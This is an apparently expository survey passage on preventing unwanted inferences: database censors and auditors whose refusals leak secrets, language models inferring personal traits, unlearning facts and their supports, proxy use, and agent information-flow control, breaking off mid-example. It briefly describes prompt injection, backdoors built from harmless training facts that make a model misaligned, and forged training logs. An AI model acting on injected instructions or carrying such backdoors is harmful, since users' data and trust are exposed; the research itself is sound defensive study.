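
How hard it is to block forbidden messages depends on how the owner defines them. A guard can easily block the string "A626", but blocking every message from which a reader could deduce the position of mars requires a test for derivability. As with databases, that test is undecidable unless the owner limits the messages and the background knowledge to simple forms that people do not write or think in.

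### Average errors and bounded outputs

A guard can make infinitely many errors and still be wrong in only a negligible share of its verdicts. Amer and colleagues show that for any policy and any pattern of use, some guard passes no forbidden output and almost never blocks a permitted one. Some finite set of strings makes up 99.9% of what the model emits in practice. A guard that passes the permitted strings in this set and blocks everything else will block a permitted output at most 0.1% of the time. Someone still has to find the right verdict for each string in the set. If the policy is undecidable, no single algorithm can do this for every finite set, because such an algorithm could decide the policy one string at a time.

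A low average error rate also gives little protection against someone who searches for the guard's errors. Suppose one in every 10,000 requests comes from an adversary who gets a forbidden output past the guard half the time, and each success causes a $1 million loss. The expected loss is then at least $50 per request, however rarely the guard errs in ordinary use.

Real outputs have a maximum length, which changes the theorem's conclusion. Only finitely many strings fit within the limit, so an exact guard always exists, if only as a list of every forbidden string, which would be far too long to use. For an undecidable policy, however, no algorithm can take a length n and construct the exact guard for outputs up to that length. If one could, we could decide whether any string was forbidden by constructing the guard for its length and running it on the string.

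A shorter program might replace the list, but there may be no such program. Amer and colleagues cite a result by Ball and colleagues that, under cryptographic assumptions, there may be no efficient filter even where an exact one exists.

A developer could instead try to prove in advance that a model never discloses a secret, so that no guard is necessary. Feng and Stiller (2026), in *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, studied this problem for prompts and outputs of limited length, counting as leaks only what an efficient program can recognise. A leaking prompt is easy to check once someone has found it, but certifying that no prompt leaks is coNP-complete for a model that makes no random choices. For a model that does make random choices, certifying that every prompt leaks with a probability of at most, say, one half is harder still, because a checker has to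 count the leaking random choices for each prompt. Language models use *attention* to combine information from different parts of a text, and Feng and Stiller found that certification takes polynomial time for certain simple models with a single attention step over the whole text. With two successive steps, it can be coNP-complete again.

Their experiments show how often a search can miss a leak. They planted secrets in models and recorded the response to each of 4,096 prompts. In 30 cases, at least one prompt made the model leak its secret. An auditor who tried 256 of the prompts at random would have found no leak in about 41% of those cases. If only one of the 4,096 prompts causes a leak, such an audit misses it 94% of the time.

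Amer and colleagues conclude that a rule against ever producing outputs with a certain meaning or effect should specify a tolerated error rate, and the pattern of use and kind of adversary to which that rate applies. They add that caution can also do harm, since the guard may unnecessarily block an output that contains a warning or a remedy.

### Keeping a history: refusing and lying

The theorem about guards concerns a fixed set of forbidden strings, but in the running example the user needed two answers to deduce where mars is. A guard that looks at one output at a time could pass both answers.

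*Controlled query evaluation*, which database researchers introduced in 1983, deals with this by keeping a history of past answers. The owner lists the secrets and what the user knows at the start. Before answering a question, a program called a *censor* checks whether the answer, combined with everything it has already told the user, would imply a secret. If so, the censor refuses to answer or lies.

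A refusal can itself reveal a secret. Suppose the secret is that Smith has measles, and a user asks whether he does. If the censor refuses when the true answer is "yes" but otherwise answers "no", a user who knows how it works can infer from a refusal that Smith has measles. To prevent this, the censor has to refuse in both cases, even though "no" would have revealed nothing the owner wanted to hide.

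A lying censor can answer "no" in both cases, and the user learns nothing. But the lies have to be consistent. Suppose the owner wants to hide both measles and mumps, and the user first asks whether Smith has at least one of them. If he does, a truthful "yes" does not reveal which. When the user then asks about measles and about mumps, the censor has to answer "no" both times, which contradicts its first answer. To avoid this, it has to answer "no" to the first question too.

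The censor can do better by combining the two methods. It tells the truth when the truth is safe, lies when only the lie is safe, and refuses when both would reveal a secret. It can then truthfully say that Smith has measles or mumps. If the user then asks whether he has measles, "yes" would reveal one secret and "no" would imply the other, so the censor refuses. The refusal reveals nothing new, because the censor would have refused whichever disease Smith had. However, users receive some false answers, which can be dangerous if the user is Smith's doctor.

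### A refusal that gives away the answer

Statistical databases have the same difficulty. The program that decides whether to answer a query to such a database is called an *auditor*. Suppose a, b and c are three employees' bonuses in thousands of dollars, all different, and the database's owner does not want users to learn anyone's exact bonus. A user who has already learned that the maximum of a, b and c is 9 now asks for the maximum of a and b.

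If the answer is 9, the auditor can give it safely. The user learns that a or b is 9 but not which. If the answer is less than 9, say 7, giving it would reveal that c is 9, because somebody's bonus must be. An auditor that checks the true answer and refuses only in the dangerous case seems to protect c. But the user can reason as follows:

1. The auditor refuses only if the maximum of a and b is below 9.
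2. It has refused, so a and b are both below 9.
3. The maximum of all three is 9, so c is 9.

The refusal reveals the fact it was meant to hide. Shmatikov's lecture slides, *Query Auditing*, give an example, credited to Kobbi Nissim, in which a refusal reveals even more. A user learns that three numbers add up to 15, then asks for the largest. The answer would reveal an exact value only if all three numbers were equal, so a refusal shows that each of them is 5.

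Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim (2005), in *Simulatable auditing*, proposed a way to stop refusals from leaking information. An auditor is *simulatable* if anyone who knows the questions so far and the past answers could predict whether it will answer the next question. Such an auditor decides whether to answer without looking at the true answer, so the user learns nothing from a refusal that they could not have worked out alone.

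In the bonus example, a simulatable auditor checks every set of bonuses that fits the first answer. In some of them, the maximum of a and b is below 9 and answering would reveal c, so the auditor always refuses. If each employee is equally likely to have the largest bonus, the answer would have been harmless two times in three.

The loss can be much greater for yes-or-no data. Suppose a user asks how many of 100 patients have an infection. An answer of 0 or 100 would reveal everyone's status, so a strict simulatable auditor has to refuse every question of this type, even the first one asked. If each patient independently has a one-half chance of infection, the probability that the answer is 0 or 100 is less than 1 in 10^29. Kenthapadi and colleagues also considered a probabilistic standard that tolerates a small chance of a breach, which lets an auditor answer more questions.

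A less drastic approach is to let the decision depend on the data but limit what a refusal reveals. Suppose the auditor in the bonus example tosses a coin when the answer is 9 and gives the answer only if the coin lands heads. It always refuses when the answer is below 9. The user gets an answer one time in three and a refusal two times in three. Half of those refusals occur because c is the largest, so a refusal raises the user's belief that c is 9 from one third to one half instead of to certainty. The auditor has to remember its decision, or a user could repeat the question until the coin landed heads. It also has to account for what the refusal revealed when it considers later questions. The auditor in *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* (2014) likewise keeps track of what past refusals have disclosed.

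### What it costs to check the history

Even without considering refusals, it can be hard to work out what a list of past answers reveals. Questions about a group's maximum are among the easy cases. The auditor can cap each person's value at the smallest maximum reported for any group that includes them. If only one member of a group has a cap as high as the group's maximum, that member's value must equal the maximum. In the bonus example, a maximum of 9 for all three people and 7 for a and b means that a and b are each at most 7, so c must be 9.

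Sums of ordinary numbers are also manageable, because an auditor can treat the answers as linear equations and solve them in polynomial time. Sums of yes-or-no values are much harder. Shmatikov gives an example with four unknowns, which one can read as whether patients W, X, Y and Z are infected. A user learns that exactly one of W, X and Y is infected, exactly one of Y and Z, and exactly one of X and Z. These equations would have many solutions if the unknowns could be any numbers, but they have only one when each patient is either infected or not. X and Y must both have the opposite status to Z, so they match each other. Since only one of W, X and Y is infected, X and Y must both be healthy, which means W and Z are infected.

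Kleinberg, Papadimitriou and Raghavan (2003) proved in *Auditing Boolean attributes* that deciding whether such answers determine anyone's status is coNP-complete. Here, unlike in the earlier coNP-complete problems, safety has a short proof. To show that a patient's status is still open, an auditor needs only one alternative set of values that fits all the answers and changes that status. Showing that no alternative exists may take a very long search. The problem is easier if every question asks about a range of one attribute, such as patients aged 30 to 40, but ranges of two attributes together already make it NP-hard.

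Kleinberg and colleagues also found a quick test that never approves unsafe questions but may reject safe ones. It checks whether each patient has a partner, meaning another patient with the opposite status who appears in exactly the same questions. If so, nobody's status can be deduced, because swapping the partners' values would leave all the answers unchanged. However, the test uses the real data, so a user might learn something from its refusals.

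Some systems avoid keeping a history by fixing in advance everything that users may learn. *Controlled Query Evaluation for Datalog and OWL 2 Profile Ontologies* (Cuenca Grau, Kharlamov and colleagues, 2015) studies censors for *ontologies*, sets of general rules that let a database answer questions about facts it does not store directly. A censor is safe if all the answers it would give, taken together with the rules, do not imply a secret. It is *optimal* if answering anything more would make it unsafe. In one example, the secret is who John's friends are. The owner makes a copy of the data in which an invented name replaces Bob's, and the censor gives only answers that follow from both the original data and the copy. Users can learn that John has a friend who is also Mary's friend, but not that this friend is Bob. This censor is safe but not optimal, because it also hides the harmless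 fact that Bob likes a certain film.

An optimal copy may not exist. Suppose the data contain one object with a link to itself, and the secret is that the data contain a loop of three links. A user may ask whether there are n objects, each with a link to every later one. The answer is "yes" for every n, since the single object can play all n parts, and these answers together do not prove that a loop exists. But in a copy with m objects, the answer for n = m + 1 is "yes" only if some object plays two parts. That object must then have a link to itself, and following the link three times makes the secret loop. So no finite copy can give all the harmless answers. Cuenca Grau and colleagues proved that for rules in Datalog, a standard database rule language, it is undecidable whether an optimal copy exists. They also found restricted kinds of rules and secrets for which one always exists, and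 in the simplest of these cases an owner can compute it in polynomial time.

There can also be several optimal censors. Cima, Lembo and colleagues (2024), in *Controlled Query Evaluation through Epistemic Dependencies*, describe a company that does not want a customer to learn both the name and the date of birth of the same person. One optimal censor reveals the name and hides the date, and another does the reverse. To avoid an arbitrary choice, a cautious system can answer "yes" only when every optimal censor would, so it confirms neither the name nor the date.

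This cautious rule can itself leak if users may ask questions containing "or". Suppose person 17 is called Ann and was born on 1 May. The system confirms neither fact on its own, but it does confirm that at least one is true, because each optimal censor reveals one of them. If the database had held only one of these facts, nothing would have been secret and the system would have confirmed that fact. A user who knows how the system works can therefore conclude that both are true. Cima and colleagues show that the system becomes safe if it first finds the facts that all optimal censors would reveal and then answers only from those.

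Answering questions in either way is coNP-complete in the size of the data. But if the policy's rules do not refer to one another in a circle, the system can rewrite each question as an ordinary database query, which a standard database can answer quickly.

### What the filter has to assume about its readers

All these filters calculate what a user could infer from the answers so far, which requires a description of what the user knew at the start. In the bonus example, an auditor might allow the answer that the maximum of a and b is 9. But if the user is the first employee and knows that a is 4, they can infer that b is 9. A simulatable auditor has the same weakness, because its guarantee covers what its decisions reveal, not what the user already knew.

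In the example of Carl the smoker from Guarnieri and colleagues, a researcher's belief that he has lung cancer must stay below 50%. Suppose the researcher knows that his father Bob also smokes and his mother Alice does not. Their system, Angerona, would calculate the researcher's belief about Carl as follows:

| What the researcher has learned | Belief that Carl has cancer |
|---|---|
| Nothing about his parents' health | 35.25% |
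| Alice has cancer | 49.5% |
| Bob has cancer | 45.75% |
| Both have cancer | 60% |

The researcher may learn about either parent but not both. Suppose the researcher already knows about Alice and asks about Bob. If Bob were healthy, the answer would lower the researcher's belief about Carl to 45%, which the policy allows. But if the filter answered when Bob was healthy and refused only when he was ill, a refusal would reveal his illness and raise the belief to 60%. The filter therefore has to refuse whether Bob is ill or healthy. Guarnieri and colleagues proved that Angerona keeps users' beliefs below the owner's limits, provided the owner has described those beliefs correctly. No filter can help if a user's belief starts above the limit.

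Calculating such beliefs is #P-hard in general, meaning it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula. Guarnieri and colleagues found a class of models for which the calculation time grows only polynomially with the size of the data. In these models, at most one chain of direct dependencies connects any two facts. A family of two parents and one child meets this condition, but adding a second child of the same parents creates two chains between the children, one through each parent.

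The filter also has to account for users who share answers. Angerona updates its estimate of each user's beliefs from that user's own questions. If one researcher asks about Alice and a colleague asks about Bob, both stay below 50%, but they reach 60% if they share their answers. The owner can guard against this by keeping one history for everyone who might cooperate, as Thuraisingham's 1987 design did for all users with the same clearance. This makes the system less useful, because one person's question about Alice can block answers about Bob for everyone else.

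Both assumptions are hard to satisfy for a public chatbot. Its operator may know little about a user beyond an account name and cannot tell which users talk to one another. Treating all users as one reader with a single history would be safer, but after millions of conversations the filter might have to refuse almost any question related to a secret. Guarnieri and colleagues say that working out exactly what attackers know and can do is an open problem even for databases, where questions follow a fixed format and the owner knows which tables exist.

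## What language models infer, and whether removing data prevents it

A guard at the output does not stop the model from reaching the restricted conclusion. A developer who wants the stricter rule "not derived" will usually try to remove the data that supports the conclusion. This can work only if the developer finds all the evidence. Experiments with language models suggest that a little evidence is often enough for a model to reach a conclusion, and that the evidence is often spread across many places.

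### Personal attributes from ordinary text

In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab, Vero and colleagues gave language models real Reddit comments and asked them to infer attributes such as the writer's location, income and sex. The models' first guess was right up to 85% of the time, and one of their first three guesses was right up to 95% of the time. People doing the same work took about 240 times as long and cost about 100 times as much. According to *SPARC* (2026), the test data consisted of 520 profiles with eight hand-labelled attributes, and the models did not rely on text memorised in training. Neither anonymising the comments nor the models' safety training prevented the inferences.

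The Reddit profiles were too sensitive to publish, so later studies often use SynthPAI, a public collection of more than 7,800 comments that language models wrote in the roles of 300 invented people. Khan, He and colleagues (2026), in *GraphProfiler*, compared three ways of profiling people with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. On SynthPAI, all three got between 86% and 89% of the attributes right, under lenient scoring that accepted the right country in place of the right city. They also ran tests on 208 real Reddit users, after deleting comments that directly stated the user's age or sex. Staab and colleagues' method, which gives the model a person's whole history, got 92.1% of the ages and sexes right, compared with 84.6% for GraphProfiler, which first sorts the posts into a network of linked facts.

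GraphProfiler also lists the posts behind each guess, typically about 3% of a real user's history. Khan and colleagues picked 30 real users whose attributes it had inferred correctly, deleted the listed posts and ran it again. It still got 73.3% of the attributes right, so for most users the rest of the history was enough. When they instead deleted the same number of posts at random, it got 88.3% right, which suggests that the listed posts did matter. Since a few random posts should carry little evidence, part of the loss in both cases may come from the method's output varying between runs.

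High average accuracy can hide errors about people who are unusual for their group. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six frontier models on three texts whose style did not fit the author's recorded age, and the models misjudged the ages. Three texts are too few to estimate an error rate, but the mistakes show that the models infer age from style. Formal writing tends to come from older people, so a model that relies on this pattern will overestimate the age of a teenager who writes formally.

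An assistant can also pass on a sensitive fact without naming it. In *InferPriv*, Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026) gave five assistants stored memories about invented users, including three records that pointed to a condition such as diabetes, pregnancy or financial distress. The assistants then answered routine messages about hotels, meals and travel. In one reply, an assistant asked a travel coordinator for a low-sugar breakfast and a refrigerator for medical supplies, so the coordinator could guess that the user had diabetes.

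Huang and colleagues counted only tasks that an assistant could complete without acting on the sensitive records. A second language model read each reply and made three guesses at the condition. The table gives the percentage of cases in which at least one of five replies revealed the condition, so the rate for a single reply is lower. The figures for guesses exclude the share that the second model also guessed when the assistant had no sensitive records.

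| Assistant | Named, ordinary prompt | Guessed, ordinary prompt | Named, privacy prompt | Guessed, privacy prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 10.3 | 40.8 | 0.0 | 25.2 |
| Sonnet-5.5 | 5.1 | 26.1 | 0.9 | 16.2 |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 3.7 | 19.4 | 0.0 | 16.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 34.0 | 55.7 | 2.9 | 27.4 |
| Muse-Spark-1.3 | 55.2 | 61.3 | 14.7 | 37.4 |

When told to protect privacy, three of the assistants almost never named the condition, but a reader could still often work it out from their replies. A filter that searches for the word "diabetes" would have passed these replies. The assistants could have been discreet with little loss of usefulness, for example by asking whether the room has a refrigerator without mentioning medicine.

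### Can people foresee or block these inferences?

*Beyond PII* (Wang, Taft and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people can tell what a text reveals about its writer, which would help them decide what to withhold. In the study, 240 people in the United States each read four short texts from SynthPAI and judged which of eight attributes a language model could infer from them. They did only a little better than chance. After learning the answer, they tried to rewrite each text to hide the attribute without changing the meaning.

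Only 28% of the participants' rewrites blocked the inference. Participants mostly paraphrased, which was the least effective strategy because it kept the clue. Replacing details with something more general or ambiguous worked better. ChatGPT's rewrites succeeded more often than the participants', and those of Rescriber, a tool for removing personal details, less often. Even a successful rewrite blocked only the model the researchers used to check it. It also covered only one short text, and the Reddit experiment shows that a long history usually contains other clues.

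People may also mind some inferences much less than others. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) showed 18 regular ChatGPT users a total of 215 inferences that a model had drawn from their conversations. For instance, a model might infer a person's health, position at work and relationship with their manager from a request for help with a sick-leave email. The participants were more curious than distressed, though most found at least one inference that made them uncomfortable. Some of these inferences were wrong or distorted, and others were accurate but described things the participant did not want the system to know or use.

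Participants were generally comfortable with the company that runs the chatbot making and using inferences, but much less comfortable with advertisers and outside apps doing so. A sample of 18 regular users is weak evidence about the public. Still, their answers suggest that a ban on making an inference is sometimes stricter than people want, and that a rule about who may use it, and for what, would suit them better.

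### Conclusions from scattered training data

In all of these experiments, the evidence was in the prompt. A model can also draw a conclusion during training, from documents it never sees together. Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, trained language models on statements of the distance between well-known cities and a city identified only by a code. Each distance places the hidden city somewhere on a circle around a known one, so it usually takes three distances to locate it. No document named the city, yet a trained model could say that it was Paris and answer further questions about it, with no distances in the prompt and without writing out any reasoning.

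Models trained on the results of individual coin tosses could likewise report whether the coin was biased, and those trained on pairs of numbers, x and f(x), could write down a definition of f. The ability was unreliable, especially in smaller models and for complicated patterns. But these models date from 2024 or earlier, so their failures are weak evidence of what a current model would miss.

In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 90 harmless facts about a person's life and tastes, such as a liking for Wagner. Each fact was true of Adolf Hitler but also of many other people. The model took on Hitler's persona and gave harmful answers on other subjects. In October 2026, researchers at Anthropic reported that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

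A developer who searches documents one at a time for a restricted conclusion would approve every document about the hidden city, because none of them states the conclusion. As with the intelligence agency's telephone book, the secret can be inferred only from the collection. To catch such cases, the developer would have to check whether the conclusion follows from all the documents combined with the model's background knowledge.

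### Removing a fact and whatever implies it

*Machine unlearning* changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never learned certain data. Most methods target one fact or a list of facts and stop when the model no longer gives the right answer. In *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024) proposed a stricter standard, under which a model has *deeply unlearned* a fact only if the fact cannot be derived, by a stated set of rules, from the facts the model still has.

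An extended version of their example shows the difference. Suppose a model knows five facts about a family:

- T: Camila's child is Wyatt.
- A: Camila's husband is Xavier.
- B: Wyatt's father is Xavier.
- C: Camila's child is Zoe.
- D: Wyatt's sister is Zoe.

There are two rules. If a woman's husband is someone's father, that person is her child. If a woman's child is someone's sister, that person is also her child. (The rules ignore stepchildren and half-sisters.) The developer wants to remove T, but deleting T alone is superficial, because T follows from A and B, and also from C and D. The developer must also delete one of A and B and one of C and D, which gives four *minimal removal sets*: {T, A, C}, {T, A, D}, {T, B, C} and {T, B, D}. Each is minimal because the model could recover T if the developer put back any one of its three facts.

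Wu and colleagues score an unlearning method on two measures. *Recall* is the share of a minimal removal set that the method deleted, using whichever set it came closest to completing. *Accuracy* is the share of facts outside that set that the method kept. A method that deletes T, A and B has a recall of 2/3, and the model can still derive T from C and D. The method also deleted one of the two facts it should have kept, so its accuracy is 1/2. Finding the closest set can be NP-hard, so Wu and colleagues generate many minimal sets at random and use the closest of those.

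They tested this on 100 fictitious people, with 400 family relationships, 300 biographical facts and 48 rules. They taught the facts to four language models, then tried to remove 55 relationships, one at a time, using four methods. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training on the target fact. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) is similar but limits how far the model drifts. The task-vector method overtrains a copy of the model on the fact and subtracts the resulting change. "Who's Harry Potter" uses an overtrained copy to adjust the probabilities of words. The table shows the percentage of other facts that remained once recall reached at least 80%.

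| Model | Gradient ascent | NPO | Task vector | Who's Harry Potter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 66 | 53 | 56 | 13 |
| Phi-1.5 | 62 | 41 | 56 | 21 |
| Llama2-7b | 77 | 69 | 64 | 7 |
| Llama3-8b | 72 | 74 | 63 | 19 |

Even the best combination destroyed 23% of the other facts to remove a single one. Gradient ascent could remove the target alone with little damage, so most of the damage came from also removing the supporting facts, sometimes more than ten of them. Facts similar to the target suffered the most damage. In the two Llama models, gradient ascent kept more than 80% of the biographical facts but only about 60% of the family relationships.

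These figures also overstate how well the methods work. A method prevents the derivation only if its deletions include a complete minimal set, which would make recall 100%. At any lower recall, the target still follows from what is left. The larger models kept more of their other facts, and Wu and colleagues suggest this is partly because they better grasp how facts are connected. All four models are small and old by current standards, so the exact numbers may not carry over to newer ones.

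### Finding and cutting the supporting facts

Wu and colleagues knew every fact and rule in advance, because they had invented them. The developer of a real model has no such list. In September 2026, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, presented a method called DUMIC that searches the model for the supporting facts. Suppose the target is that Ron and Ginny Weasley, from the Harry Potter novels, are siblings. The method works as follows:

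1. It asks the model for facts about Ron and collects the names in the answers. It also decodes names from the model's intermediate layers, which reveals associations that the answers leave out.
2. It asks the model how each new name relates to the previous one, and repeats the search from there until a chain reaches Ginny. One such chain says that Arthur is Ron's father and also Ginny's.
3. Another language model discards chains that do not support the target.
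4. Each remaining fact gets a cost equal to the model's confidence in it. The method finds the cheapest set of facts that breaks every chain, and unlearns those facts together with the target.

Treating each derivation as a chain between two names reduces the last step to finding a minimum cut through a network, which a computer can do in polynomial time. The hitting set problem, which also arises in repairing database leaks, is NP-complete. But the method misses derivations that do not form a chain, such as identifying someone by ruling out everyone else.

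The experiments used 100 target facts from the novels and two models with about 30 billion parameters each. The table gives results for one unlearning method, a form of NPO that also trains on facts worth keeping. The score for broken support is 0 if the model's supporting chains are as strong as before and 1 if all of them are broken. The other columns give the percentage of nearby facts for which the model's answer did not change.

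| What the developer unlearns | Qwen: support broken | Qwen: nearby facts kept | Gemma: support broken | Gemma: nearby facts kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The target only | 0.56 | 95 | 0.39 | 93 |
| The target and all supporting facts found | 0.95 | 61 | 1.00 | 20 |
| The target and the cheapest cut | 0.88 | 89 | 0.58 | 84 |

Cutting did much less damage than deleting all the supporting facts. The difference was largest for gradient ascent on Gemma, where deleting them all reduced the scores for nearby facts and general reasoning to zero. With the minimum cut, those scores were about 91% and 70%, respectively.

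But the score for broken support is an average over chains, and a model can recover the target from a single intact chain. The search also misses some chains, finding 1,376 valid ones in Gemma against 2,794 in a reference network that the researchers had built from the novels. On Qwen, the average score across five unlearning methods worsened from 0.99 for 50 targets to 0.92 for 100 and 0.73 for 200. A developer with thousands of facts to remove would probably get even worse results.

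Unlearning can also be easy to undo. In *SoK*, a survey of 187 works on keeping data out of models, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) distinguish shallow forgetting from forgetting that survives small changes to the model's parameters. They made such changes to unlearned versions of an image classifier to see whether deleted knowledge would return. Most of these versions behaved quite differently from one retrained without the data, which suggests that much of the knowledge was still recoverable. For some unlearning methods that come with a statistical certificate, they also proved a limit on how much knowledge a small change can bring back.

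Even perfect deep unlearning leaves the rules of inference in place. A user who restores the removed information by telling the model that Arthur is the father of both Ron and Ginny will get back the deleted conclusion that they are siblings.

### What provenance can certify

The surest way to remove an item is to retrain the model from scratch without it. A *provenance check* examines records of where training data came from and which data the developer used. If the records are trustworthy, the check can certify that a given item was not used in training. This matters to a person who has asked a company to stop using their data, or an author whose book the company had no right to copy.

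A developer's own records may not be enough to show that a model wasn't trained on disputed data. *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay, 2026) describes research showing that a developer can forge them. The developer trains on the disputed data, then presents a log that attributes the same sequence of changes in the model to other data. An outsider who checks the log would find nothing wrong with it. A trusted third party could watch the training instead, though this would add complexity.

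Even a genuine certificate covers only how the model was produced. Alkhatib and colleagues point out that generative models have reproduced copyrighted content that was never in their training data. A model retrained without one customer's medical record can still infer that customer's illness from a pattern in other people's purchases, as can a model trained with differential privacy.

Certified unlearning has the same limit. Instead of retraining, the developer adjusts the model so that an observer could hardly distinguish it from a retrained one, under an inequality like that of differential privacy. A certificate that satisfies this inequality also limits how far the two models' outputs can differ. Alkhatib and colleagues argue that it implies nothing about outputs, since a small difference in parameters can cause a large difference in behaviour, but their objection is fair only for methods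 that just measure the distance between two sets of parameters. With ε = 1 and δ = 0, if the retrained model has a 10% chance of revealing something, the unlearned model has at most a 27% chance. But the retrained model's own chance may be 90%, and then the bound is useless.

Alkhatib and colleagues would rather have a model that was trained on someone's data, with a certified limit on how often it reveals that data, than a model that never saw the data but may reveal it anyway. They propose setting such limits by testing a model's outputs on sample cases. The guarantee is an average over cases like those in the sample, so it does not cover a user who searches for a prompt that makes the model reveal the data. It also applies only to what the model outputs, not to what it infers.

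### Conclusions that a model uses but never states

An inference can affect a model's decisions even if the model never outputs it. In 2012, the American retailer Target drew criticism for using customers' purchases to predict which customers were pregnant and sending them advertisements for baby products. In *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems*, Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017) accept that nobody can stop a company with enough background knowledge from being able to make such predictions. They ask instead that its programs "simulate ignorance" by not letting the prediction affect decisions.

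A program makes *proxy use* of a protected trait if some intermediate result inside it meets two conditions: it is strongly associated with the trait, and it influences the output. Datta and colleagues measure the association between an intermediate result X and a trait Z by

d(X, Z) = 1 − (H(X|Z) + H(Z|X)) / H(X, Z),

where H(X|Z) is the Shannon entropy of X that remains once Z is known, and H(X, Z) is the entropy of the pair. The result is 1 if each determines the other and 0 if they are independent. The association has to run in both directions because a complete purchase history may predict pregnancy, but pregnancy does not predict a complete purchase history. If predicting the trait were enough, almost any program that reads detailed data would count as using it.

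To measure influence, an analyst replaces the intermediate result with its value for another randomly chosen person, leaves everything else unchanged, and finds the probability that the output changes.

The definition can detect a disguised use. Suppose a shop identifies pregnant customers perfectly from their purchases. It shows advertisements for baby products to pregnant customers who usually look at advertisements and to non-pregnant customers who usually ignore them. If half of the customers are pregnant, and half of each group usually look at advertisements, then half of each group receives the baby advertisements, so the output has no association with pregnancy. But the intermediate result "looks pregnant" has an association of 1 with pregnancy. Replacing it with a random customer's value changes it half the time, and the output changes whenever it does, so its influence is 1/2.

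### Why input-output behaviour is not enough

Datta and colleagues proved that no definition based only on a program's inputs and outputs can meet four reasonable conditions:

- *Explicit use*: if changing the trait itself as an input can change the output, the program uses the trait.
- *Preprocessing*: replacing an input with a calculation that always gives the same value does not end the use.
- *Dummy*: adding or removing an input that has no effect makes no difference.
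- *Independence*: a program whose inputs are independent of the trait does not use it.

The earlier example of the two floors shows the contradiction. Let m, the protected trait, be 1 if Mars is upstairs, a be 1 if John is upstairs, and b be 1 if they are on different floors. All combinations of a and b are equally likely, so any two of the three values are independent, but together they determine the third.

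1. A program reads b and m and outputs 1 if they differ. By explicit use, it uses m.
2. Give the program a as an extra input that it ignores. By the dummy condition, it still uses m.
3. Replace b with the calculation "a differs from m", which always has the same value. By preprocessing, the program still uses m.
4. The program now compares a with m, then compares the result with m again. The two comparisons cancel, so the output is always a, and m has no effect. By the dummy condition, one can remove m, and the program "output a" still uses m.
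5. But a is independent of m, so by independence the program does not use m.

Datta and colleagues avoid the contradiction by making the definition depend on the text of the program. A program that compares a with m twice and one that outputs a directly can then receive different verdicts, even though they behave identically. A developer could therefore hide proxy use by rewriting a program, so the method assumes an honest developer who gives the auditor full access.

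### Detecting, judging and repairing proxy use

The detection procedure checks every part of the program and reports each one whose association with the protected trait and influence on the program's output exceed chosen thresholds. It finds every instance that the definition covers for the given programming language. The auditor needs data that include the protected trait, so checking whether a program infers pregnancy may require the auditor to infer which people are pregnant.

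A person then decides which uses are wrong, because the measurements do not determine this. In one test, a program for identifying students who needed help used short study time, a proxy for alcohol consumption. Datta and colleagues considered this acceptable, since study time is clearly relevant to grades. In another test, a program for targeting contraceptive advertisements in Indonesia used low education as a proxy for religion, which they found more troubling.

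If the reviewer rejects a use, the repair procedure replaces that part of the program, or a smaller part within it, with a constant. It picks the replacement that reduces accuracy the least and repeats until no rejected use remains. When Datta and colleagues planted proxies in a program and repaired it, accuracy fell in proportion to the proxy's influence.

One of their experiments also shows why deleting an input is a poor substitute for repairing the program. They trained a program to predict income from census data without marital status, but it used relationship status, which is nearly the same thing. When they removed relationship status and retrained, the new program contained another proxy that combined age, sex and investment losses. Deleting those inputs as well could have made the predictions much worse. The repair removed the proxy and left most of the program unchanged.

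### Could the method scale to a language model?

Datta and colleagues tested decision trees, collections of trees and linear models. They say a deep neural network written in their programming language would be impossibly large. A network's parts are also harder to separate, because a proxy can be spread over many numbers that each have little influence. One layer of a language model may hold thousands of these numbers. A layer of 4,096 has more than 10^1,200 possible groups, so an auditor cannot try them all.

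An auditor could train a reader to find a trait instead of trying every group. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) shows that this can work with a small sample of a model's internal state. Some language models keep a running summary, called a recurrent state, of the text they have read. For each of SynthPAI's 300 authors, a reader received only 0.174% of the numbers in this state and none of the author's comments. Its age estimates had an average error of 6.56 years, compared with 11.30 years for always guessing the median, and 47.7% of them were within five years, compared with 24.0% for the median guess.

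This is evidence of association in only one direction. The state also encodes much besides age, so it is not a proxy for age under Datta and colleagues' definition, and the auditor would have to isolate a part that encodes age and little else. Concept erasure methods can do this for simple linear patterns. The auditor would then have to test that part's influence by swapping it between two writers and observing what the model does. Almost any internal change will alter some word in free text, so the test makes most sense for a definite decision, such as whether to approve a loan.

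Human reviewers would also find it harder to judge what a model is doing, because they can understand that a program uses study time but may not understand what a pattern in thousands of numbers represents. The auditor would no longer be guaranteed to find every instance, since they can look only for traits on a list and patterns the reader can learn. Such a test can show that a model's loan decisions depend on an applicant's inferred age, but if the result is negative, the auditor may just have looked in the wrong place.

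## Guarantees that can be checked in systems built around a language model

The software around a language model is ordinary code that engineers can analyse, even though nobody can list all the information the model contains. An *agent* is a language model connected to tools, such as programs that read files or send email. The model only outputs a request to use a tool. A separate program carries out the request and can first check whether it is allowed. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) recommends treating the model as an untrusted component, as an operating system treats the programs it runs, and enforcing security rules at the point where the model's requests become actions.

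Much of this work responds to *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or document that the agent will read. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives designers the rule of thumb that anything an agent can do for its user could also happen through a model's mistake or an injected instruction.

### Tracing one email

Information-flow control gives every item an agent reads two labels. A confidentiality label lists the people who may read the item, and an integrity label records whether it came from a trusted source. Anything the model writes gets the combined labels of everything it has read, so only people who may read all the sources may read the result, and the result is trusted only if all the sources are.

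One of Microsoft's examples shows how this stops a leak:

1. Alex asks an agent to deal with the unanswered emails in an inbox.
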